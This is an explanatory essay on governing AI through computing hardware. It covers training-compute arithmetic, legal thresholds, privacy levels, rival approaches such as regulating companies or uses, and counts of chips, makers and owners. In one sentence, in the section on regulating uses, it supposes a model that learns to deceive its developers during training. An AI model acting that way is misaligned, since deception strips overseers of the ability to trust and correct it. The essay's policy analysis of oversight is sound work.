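# Compute as a narrow and privacy-friendly target for AI governance

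## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through computing hardware. In this field, "compute" refers to both computing power and the chips that supply it. A government might restrict who can buy the chips, ask owners where their chips are, require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, or attach legal duties to any AI model whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. Governments have adopted or proposed each of these measures since 2022.

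Advocates of governing AI through compute often add that rules on advanced AI chips should not affect ordinary people and should reveal little about anyone. They reason that the chips are expensive physical objects that few firms make and few buyers can afford in bulk. Whether they are right depends on the specific rule and on calculations about what the chips do.

### Chips, training and inference

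An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, unlike the chips in phones and home computers. The best known is Nvidia's H100. AI chips are fast because they do many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what an AI model requires. A FLOP is one such operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which gave the claim its standard form, takes 990 trillion FLOP per second as the H100's peak and assumes that the chip reaches about 30 per cent of that in real training.

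A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it usually takes far less computation than the original training. Inference is running the model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question.

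Two rules of thumb estimate the compute needed for inference and training. Processing one token, called a forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so inference takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOP. Very long inputs need more compute than these rules estimate, and if a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

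PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from official EU guidance of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure in the guidance. A single H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak would need about eight years to do this much computing, and a thousand of them would need a little under three days. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes only 7.6 trillion FLOP, which one chip can do in a small fraction of a second. It would take about ten billion such answers for inference to use as much compute as training. Across the industry, however, most AI compute was already going to running models by 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues.

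AI developers must own or rent the chips they use, and most rent. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google keeps the chips in its data centres, and the customer sends work to them over a network. US rules call the basic service "infrastructure as a service". Since the provider usually bills by the chip-hour, it knows how many chips a customer used and for how long.

That billing record matters because a training run's compute can be estimated from the hardware it used. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI let developers choose between two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Another model in the guidelines, with one billion parameters, took 370,000 hours of H100 time and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their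 peak speed. The architecture-based method starts from the model's design, as in the sum above. A cloud provider could estimate the hardware figure from its own records, but the architecture figure requires the parameter count and dataset size, which leading developers now tend not to disclose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, says one advantage of compute is that chip providers could potentially verify a total without seeing proprietary information.

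The total is less exact than a count of chips. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way. For the largest models, it also counts some inference as training. For example, if a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial text and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a "parent" model, it also excludes the computing that went into the parent. A small model can therefore owe much of its ability to computing that isn't in its own total.

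These details matter legally because laws use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

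### Where the claim came from

The idea goes back at least to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). Tim Hwang wrote mostly about chip design, supply chains and the economics of automation, but in his conclusion he observed that hardware is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to move out of regulators' reach. He was not certain this would last. Methods that learn from fewer examples might reduce the need for computing, and dependence on scarce chips would itself give people a reason to look for such methods. He also expected training to stay in a small number of large facilities while inference spread to phones and other devices. This would help privacy, since a phone that can sort its owner's photographs by itself need not send them to anybody. But the same kind of chip also lets a malicious user avoid the cloud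 services where someone might have noticed and stopped him, which is awkward for later advocates of compute governance.

Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and several co-authors turned the observation into policy proposals. In 2023 he and Janet Egan proposed that cloud providers be required to identify their large customers. He and Konstantin Pilz also estimated how many large data centres exist. Yonadav Shavit described, also in 2023, how chips might keep secure logs of the computations they run. In February 2024 Heim, Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and sixteen others published the paper that most later writers start from. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang as one of the first to make the observation, and they base their case on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

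In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter account for general readers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could be used to infringe civil liberties. They also note that several of the longer paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and say that readers are right to be suspicious of bias. In both texts, the promise of privacy depends on governments leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, collecting no more than they need, and keeping what they collect secure.

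### Narrow, privacy-friendly, unique

The claim bundles together three assertions that can be true or false separately.

One part of the claim is that compute is a narrow target, meaning that a rule on it covers few people, firms and devices. Sastry and colleagues argue this partly from price. The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identity of foreign customers who rent enough computing to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. They estimate that this much computing costs at least $100 million, far more than any consumer or university laboratory could afford. If anything, that figure is too low, because their calculation is for the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same assumptions give more than $500 million for 10^26. A rule with a lower threshold would cover more people, as would the same rule after chips became cheaper, so how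 narrow the target is depends on the rule and the date.

Advocates also claim that such rules are privacy-friendly, meaning that the authorities learn little about those the rules cover. They sometimes support this with evidence that the rules are narrow, which is a different property. Heim and colleagues write that identity checks on direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing would impose "almost no privacy burdens on consumers", because consumers are not the buyers. That is a good reason, but it leaves open what the checks reveal about the buyers, and it doesn't protect people whose information is on the buyers' machines. An order obliging one chatbot company to hand over its logs would cover a single firm and expose the conversations of millions of people. A register of every gaming card in the world would be very broad, but if it listed only serial numbers and no owners, it would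 reveal almost nothing about anyone.

The last claim is that compute is unique, meaning that no other target would work as well. This is the most ambitious of the three claims and the one that careful authors hedge most. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models, and conclude that governing it is "perhaps more effective" than governing the others. They expect rules on the deployment of AI to remain necessary, and they accept that direct tests of what a model can do may eventually support better-targeted policies than compute totals. Their comparison leaves out rules on large AI companies themselves, enforced through filings, audits and inspections. If compute is a narrow target because there are so few of these companies, a regulator might be able to regulate them directly instead.

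### Personal data and commercial secrets

Much of the information collected under compute rules is confidential but not private in the ordinary sense, so "privacy" also needs a definition. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, and is identifiable if someone could pick them out directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier.

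Suppose a laboratory rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. A rival who knew those two numbers could work out, on the assumptions above, that the laboratory has enough compute for a training run of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and so roughly how large a model to expect. That is a commercial secret, possibly a valuable one, but it is information about a company, not personal data. The same customer file also holds the name, email address and passport number of the engineer who opened the account, which are personal data but would be of little use to the rival.

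If a doctoral student rents eight chips in her own name, her chip-hours relate to an identifiable person, so the usage figure becomes personal data. Whether the same database entry counts as personal data therefore depends on who the customer is. This is one reason the privacy argument relies so heavily on a threshold that excludes individuals.

The law protects commercial and personal information separately, and a safeguard for one does not necessarily protect the other. When the European Commission promises confidentiality for what it obtains while supervising AI developers, it specifically mentions intellectual property, business information, trade secrets and public security. Personal information about a developer's engineers falls under data protection law.

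### Six levels of information

How much a compute rule reveals depends mainly on what someone has to find out in order to apply it. There are six levels, from the shallowest to the deepest:

1. Who makes and buys chips. Under an international chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip.
2. Where chips are. The 2023 executive order required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.
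3. Who rents them. A know-your-customer rule (KYC) obliges a cloud provider to establish and record the identity of a customer before it rents out computing.
4. How much is used. A developer notifies the European Commission that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.
5. What type of work runs. A cloud provider infers from network traffic whether a cluster is training a model or serving one, since inference for the public needs a constant flow of internet traffic and training mostly reads data stored on site.
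6. What the work contains. To enforce a ban on training models with biological data, someone or something has to examine the data.

"Governing compute" can refer to very different measures. Sastry and colleagues discuss everything from chip registries to workload monitoring, and they say that crude versions of workload monitoring could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. Two people may therefore both support compute governance while one means customs paperwork for chips and the other means inspecting what customers are running. This ambiguity probably explains some of the disagreement between advocates and civil-liberties critics, since a defence of chip registries does not answer an objection to workload monitoring.

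The levels rank what a check has to examine, which can be more than the government receives. Sastry and colleagues hope for hardware that would inspect a computation and report only a single bit, compliant or not. Records can also reveal more together than they do separately. A purchase record, an address and a customer's name each reveal fairly little, but a regulator who joins them to a month-by-month record of use can follow one identifiable customer's work over time without reading any of it.

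## The conceptual argument: how chips differ from data, algorithms and people

The case for governing compute rests on a comparison. To build an AI model, developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. They spread the argument over many pages, but it comes down to six steps:

1. The most capable models take huge amounts of compute to train.
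2. Some harms from such models could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, so governments need a way to prevent them in advance.
3. Rules on how people use finished models cannot do this alone.
4. Governments therefore need to follow the development of models, and they can do so by tracking something that developers cannot do without.
5. Of the things developers need, compute is the easiest to detect, withhold and measure, and very few companies supply it.
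6. So where governments have good reason to govern AI through its inputs, compute is a good input to choose.

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules on how people use AI models are not enough. Copies of a finished model run on modest hardware, and people can share or steal them, so no regulator could find every copy. A model can also do serious damage even when few people use it. If one user gets the design of a new pathogen from a model, they can send the design to anyone, and restricting access to the model no longer helps.

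Someone who doubts that the harms are so large, or thinks that rules on use are enough, can accept everything Sastry and colleagues say about chips and still see no reason to regulate them. Privacy doesn't appear in any of the six steps. Sastry and colleagues treat it separately, as one of the things compute governance puts at risk.

### The four properties

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips, housed in a building that can cover several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a great deal of power. Most such buildings show up on satellite images. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground when they wrote. More importantly for privacy, they acknowledge that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside. To provide that information,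 the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical thing that somebody holds. While it is being used for one company's training run, it cannot be used for another's, and whoever holds it can cut off a user by disconnecting the network. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, however, at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Patents, contracts and criminal law slow copying, but they work poorly across borders and may restrain only people who obey the law.

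Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. A regulator can therefore work out what a cluster can do. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, the usual attempt to measure it, vary between fields and favour older researchers.

The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can do some of the steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Newcomers would need many years and billions of dollars to catch up. A government that can impose rules on a few such companies can therefore apply those rules to almost every new chip.

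Some of these properties are more permanent than others. A chip will always be a physical object that only a limited number of people can use at once. The supply of chips is concentrated today, but Sastry and colleagues accept that this could change.

### Comparing chips with ideas and people

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
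|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The table's ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and other experts might rate some inputs differently. For example, leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, so an unpublished algorithm may be easier to withhold than the "low" rating suggests. But compute rates better than every other input on every row, and changing one or two ratings would not alter the order.

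Finished models are a harder case for the argument. Training turns scarce chips into a file that people can copy. Sastry and colleagues raise this problem when they compare compute with uranium. Someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs enriched uranium to make one, but someone who downloads a model's weights already has what all that computing produced. They conclude that a person with moderate skill could use published weights to bypass the cost of training altogether. The copying argument is therefore a good reason to govern chips before a model exists, but governing them will do much less once people can download the weights.

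Compute's privacy advantage is clearest in comparison with people. Governments already influence the supply of AI researchers by granting visas and paying for education. To go further and stop a particular training method from spreading, a government would have to find out who had learned it, whom they had told, where they had gone to work and what they were planning to publish. All of that is personal data, and some of it concerns what people think and whom they associate with. Sastry and colleagues say that civil liberties rightly limit the governance of talent. Recording who owns which chips is far less intrusive than tracking what people know.

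However, this shows only that watching chips is better than watching researchers, which is about the worst alternative and one that few people in the debate have proposed.

### Why "governable" does not mean "private"

The four properties show that a government can govern compute, but not that doing so would preserve privacy. In some ways they suggest the opposite, because they make chips convenient to monitor whether an official wants to know very little or everything. Cars are also easy to see, impound and count, which helps governments license them but also lets a network of number-plate cameras follow a driver across a country.

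Rules on compute protect privacy only if they are limited. One possible limit is to collect only shallow information, such as who buys chips and where the chips are. Another is to exempt small users. An exemption protects a doctoral student who rents eight chips, but not patients whose records a large health company processes on a rented cluster. A rule that covers only who owns chips and where they are protects the patients too, and reveals little about the student beyond whether she owns any chips.

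If a law could have only one of these limits, stopping at the shallow levels would protect privacy more, but the regulator would be unable to tell a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. The argument for governing compute began with harms that governments must prevent in advance, and the information most useful for preventing them (what is running, and on what data) also reveals the most about people. No feature of the hardware removes that conflict, although technical checks that report very little might reduce it.

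### The authors' concessions and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They write that computing is part of almost everything people do, so monitoring it could reveal private and sensitive matters. Even reports about large cloud customers could expose individuals. Cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not stealing their work, and monitoring for a regulator makes that harder to give. Records gathered in one place would attract thieves. Some AI companies restrict certain details of how they trained a model to a select group of employees, and each report to a government creates another opportunity for a leak. Sastry and colleagues also take seriously a sceptic's worry that, as ordinary firms use more compute, a threshold for identity checks that looks high today could later cover much of the industry.

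Their answer is a set of five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips out of the rules.
2. Use practices and technologies that protect privacy, beginning with simple ones such as asking for less information and letting fewer people see it.
3. Keep compute controls for harms that governments have to prevent in advance, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.
4. Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
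5. Put safeguards into law, including limits on what regulators may ask for and from whom, review by the courts, protection for whistle-blowers and public reports.

Most of the privacy protection comes from the exemption for small-scale computing and the legal limits on what regulators may ask. Both are recommendations, and a government can adopt the controls without them.

The yearly review could also work against the exemption. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds in response to more efficient algorithms and hardware, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, requires a reassessment every year. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a regulator worried about a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, will want to keep lowering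 the threshold. As it falls, the rule will come closer to covering university laboratories and eventually people at home. A regulator worried only about whoever is furthest ahead can instead raise the threshold as the leaders use more compute, which will keep the rule narrow.

Sastry and colleagues say that the effect of better algorithms on compute governance depends largely on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. They discuss this in terms of effectiveness, but it matters just as much for privacy.

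### Regulating the companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the few large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten US firms are at the frontier. A covered company might have to report regularly on its tests and any dangerous abilities it had found, or appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board. Under the strictest rules, it might be inspected constantly, as nuclear power stations are.

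Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to thresholds of training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet they think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a bill then before California's governor. Models of this kind do better the longer they run on a question, so part of their ability comes from inference, which a training total leaves out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up the initial stage of training, regulators could track chips and energy to see which companies were pulling ahead and roughly predict what the next model could do. Regulators lose some of that foresight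 when improvement comes from elsewhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the total is hard to define, because it could include or exclude the compute used to generate synthetic training data and the compute used in failed runs. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, contains the opposite view, that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The European Commission has already answered both questions in its guidelines, so a regulator can evidently settle on a definition. It is more doubtful that several regulators would settle on the same one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect American states to disagree. They add that developers might keep models just under the threshold, which would give regulators a reason to audit how laboratories train them. A simple compute threshold could therefore lead to quite detailed inspection.

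These objections apply to using compute to trigger duties on models, but not to a chip registry or export limits, which don't depend on how a model such as o1-mini became good at mathematics.

A rule triggered by a company's spending would be as narrow as most compute rules. Applying the trigger would reveal nothing about individuals, since the spending figure comes from company accounts, but the duties that follow might reveal a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that rules on models overlook the danger of failing to vet employees for insider threats. Vetting means background checks on named people, and regulation modeled on the nuclear industry's would add security clearances. They also argue that keeping a widely used AI system safe requires continuous monitoring. If a law required that monitoring and it extended to conversations, it would expose users as well as staff.

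A rule based on spending would miss companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, and that strict rules on who may possess a model would seriously threaten personal liberty. They are less worried about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, because bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related firms as one. But the rule would also miss secret projects and people who steal models, because neither would file accounts. Records of chip sales might at least expose the secret projects, which is a reason to want both kinds of rule. The two can also overlap, since Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a trigger based on spending on compute, or on having trained one model above 10^26 FLOP.

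The company approach has attracted some official interest. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal first to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts.

### Regulating the uses instead

A government could also regulate what people do with AI instead of regulating chips or companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, prefers this approach. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that a model is a mathematical function and can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He therefore wants laws to deal with risky applications such as medicine, hold people liable for the harm they do, and make operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.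 If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he says would be a big job but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

Rules on how AI is used can reach many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

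Such rules can also require access to personal data. To find out whether a bank's model unfairly rejects some groups of applicants, someone has to look at the applications, including incomes and addresses. The bank already has this information, and other laws govern how it handles it, so the rule may lead to little extra data collection. A chip registry, however, would not need any of this data.

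Rules on use and rules on compute have nearly opposite gaps. A registry of advanced chips won't catch a biased hiring tool, which may be small enough to run on an office computer. A rule on hiring tools doesn't address a company that lets a foreign government steal its model weights, or a model that learns to deceive its developers during training. A criminal who runs a copied model at home would also ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and catching him through a rule on use would mean monitoring home computers, which is the intrusion that critics of compute governance fear.

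Regulators still need targets other than compute. The advantage of compute is that records of chips might reveal a large project that nobody has declared, while rules on companies and uses mostly depend on someone coming forward.

### Centralised power and intrusive enforcement

In July 2023, before the paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared, Howard criticised *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for advanced AI. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, also worked on the compute paper. Howard argues that limits on training compute cannot be enforced without watching everyone. Chips for computer games can also train models, and by his account the world had more computing capacity in games than in AI in 2023. Volunteers could join their machines over the internet, as people already had for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. He quotes Shavit, who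 helped develop the idea of secure logs on chips and who wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing people's use of their own computers, and that this would be ethically unacceptable. Shavit meant this as a limit on what governments should do, but Howard argues that the rules would not work unless governments exceeded that limit.

Sastry and colleagues reply by leaving home computers out. They would rather let some people escape the rule than extend it to everyone's computer. In 2024 they considered training across scattered gaming machines technically infeasible, though they accepted that it was possible in principle. If it became practical, they wrote, governments might have to rely more on other tools.

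Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much evasion a rule can tolerate. A reporting duty meant to warn a government about the largest projects still works if a few enthusiasts slip past it. A ban on ever training a certain kind of model fails as soon as one person trains one, so officials enforcing it will always have a reason to look at smaller machines. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and liberty, compares such scrutiny to the hunt for Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. In both cases some of the threats were real, but the measures still did more harm than good. Howard's objection is therefore strong against such bans but weak against chip registries.

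Howard also objects to the concentration of power. If only a few companies can hold the most capable models while everyone else gets a restricted service, those companies gain an enormous advantage, and the licensing board decides who may compete with them. This concerns him mainly if AI becomes extremely powerful. If it doesn't, he says, the rules would be unnecessary and might let companies capture their regulator, but society could live with that.

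Advocates acknowledge the dangers of central control, and Sastry and colleagues list regulatory capture and the suppression of dissent among them. But Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that governments can also use compute to spread power, by giving academics, start-ups and poorer countries access to publicly owned chips. A high threshold also helps, because it spares small rivals the costs of regulation, which fall on the biggest companies. These measures only partly address the danger, because an agency that hands out chips can also refuse them, and a licence requirement will start to apply to a small rival just as it grows large enough to compete with the biggest companies.

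Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, makes a broader objection: policymakers may swap a hypothetical danger from powerful AI for a real one, authoritarian control over computation and science. In his key points for the institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he calls global control of AI through a worldwide authority "both unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries press ahead. He prefers continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. Sastry and colleagues cite his concerns about privacy, economic costs and central control, and offer their guardrails in response. His objection to a worldwide authority has less force against their proposals, because many of them, such as identity checks by cloud companies, need only one country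 to pass a law, although an international chip registry would need wide agreement.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that inspecting the data centres where training happens becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Keeping the restrictions effective would therefore take "increasingly draconian measures". They also think restriction makes everyone less safe, because if many products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And they doubt that a state may legitimately limit people's freedom based on beliefs about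 AI that reasonable people reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to withholding compute, which much of compute governance does not do. A company that reports a large training run keeps its chips, for example, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements and early warning systems. Sastry and colleagues largely agree with them about the trend, and expect that more and more risky abilities will become available on computers their rules would not cover. They think compute governance may affect when an ability spreads and who gets it first, rather than whether it spreads. They would use the delay to build defences, which is similar to the "resilience" that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend instead of nonproliferation.

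## Industry counts: how many chips, makers and owners a rule would reach

Advocates often argue that compute is a narrow target by comparing AI chips with chips in general. Sastry and colleagues, using a method developed by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips in 2022. "Advanced" here means 7 nanometres or smaller, a label for a manufacturing generation that no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.

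The 1 in 400,000 figure is weak evidence that a rule would be narrow, because most of the world's chips are simple parts in cars, toys and washing machines, which nobody has proposed to regulate as AI hardware. It also doesn't measure how many people a rule would reach, since a million AI chips could belong to one company or to a million students. That number depends on who makes, owns and rents the chips.

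### How many AI chips there are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing in AI, estimates chip sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 volume at about 800,000 chips and that of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, at about 110,000. Google publishes no count, but Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on its TPU chips in 2025, at roughly $4,000 to $12,000 each, which implies one to three million chips. The world total is therefore well above ten million.

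A 2025 chip does much more work than a 2022 one, so Epoch AI also converts every chip into H100 equivalents based on its peak speed. The companies it covers sold more than 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025, about half of the roughly 20 million they had sold in total.

AI chips are still a tiny share of all chips by number. In a short industry commentary, *Same industry. Same supply chains. Completely different economics*, Ghauri (2026) gives fewer than 20 million AI chips out of more than a trillion. That is at most 1 in 50,000, or 0.002 per cent. His own percentage is a hundred times larger and can't be right. If his chip numbers are roughly correct, the share has grown about eightfold since 2022.

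By value, AI chips are a large part of the industry. Nvidia's data-centre division alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, when worldwide chip revenue was about $800 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12 per cent of that year's most advanced production of logic, the part of a chip that calculates rather than stores data. That share isn't directly comparable with the "less than 1 per cent" for 2022, which counts finished chips, because one AI chip uses far more silicon than a phone's processor. But repeating the 2022 figure today would give the false impression that AI chips are still a niche product.

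The estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges span a factor of about two. In January 2026 the database put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but Amazon's own figure a month later was 1.4 million. Makers know how many chips they have sold, but outsiders have to estimate, so a government that wants an accurate count would need makers and buyers to report to it, as under a chip registry.

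### The makers

The supply chain is narrowest at ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. In 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. The newest AI chips in Epoch AI's supply-chain estimates use 3 to 5 nanometre silicon from TSMC.

Chip design is a little less concentrated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5 per cent, followed by Google at about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon at 5 per cent each, and Huawei at 3 per cent. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share above 90 per cent, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the difference between the two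 figures is not evidence that Nvidia has lost market share.

A rule on these companies would apply to perhaps a dozen firms and, among individuals, only to their employees. But its effects could spread much further. The four big US designers use only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, so a rule that slowed all of TSMC's advanced factories would mostly affect other products, such as phones and ordinary computers.

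Other parts of an AI chip make a more precise target. The same four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and over 90 per cent of the packaging process that joins this memory to the logic. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of the memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. The controls worked through a handful of memory makers and didn't require anyone to identify AI users.

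China also has suppliers that rules on TSMC don't reach. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes Cambricon's chips. Huawei long relied on TSMC for logic chips and on imported memory, until the United States tightened its export controls. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei and Cambricon together sold the equivalent of about 560,000 H100s in 2025, around 5 per cent of the total Epoch tracks. The gap in coverage is small, but Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times what it sold in 2025.

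### Owners and renters

Ownership is also concentrated, and has become more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

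That leaves slightly less than a quarter for everyone else. Some of it belongs to xAI, and some to newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups a "significant minority" of the world's computing power under "Other". This remainder is equivalent to nearly 5 million H100s. If it were all in clusters of 1,000 chips, it would have at most about 5,000 owners, but in servers of eight it could have 600,000. The real number depends on how many small owners there are, which can't be worked out from market shares. A registry of only the five largest owners would be very narrow but still record most of the world's AI computing power. One that covered every AI chip might be a hundred or a thousand times broader.

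A chip registry would also have to track chips as they pass between companies. Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers, such as Dell and Supermicro, rather than to the final owner. One estimate from 2023 attributed only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to complete H100 servers that it built itself. If only Nvidia had to report its sales, many entries would name an assembler instead of the final owner.

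Renting adds more layers between a chip's owner and its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Meta owns an enormous number of chips but also rents some from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents computing from newer cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. A cloud provider that checks its customer's identity may find only that the customer is another cloud provider.

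Renters far outnumber owners, and nobody outside the cloud companies has a good idea of how many there are. In 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim guessed in 2023 that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, rented more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. Using the earlier assumptions for an H100, 1,000 of these chips running for two months could do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. The guess is now out of date, since OpenAI's computing power alone grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

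A rule is most likely to reach individuals if it covers renters. An H100 costs about $25,000 and a server with eight of them about $280,000, so few people buy one for themselves. But a doctoral student can afford to rent the same eight chips for a day, which costs about $1,075 at the hourly rate of $5.60 per chip that Sastry and colleagues assumed. An identity check on everyone who rents an AI chip would therefore cover students, hobbyists and people starting companies, while a check on those who rent 1,000 chips for months would cover almost none of them.

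### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

These counts leave out the chips ordinary people are most likely to own. Epoch AI excludes gaming cards, professional workstation cards and chips for cars, mainly because they are less suited to major AI work. It notes that close to 90 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so these other products are a much smaller business.

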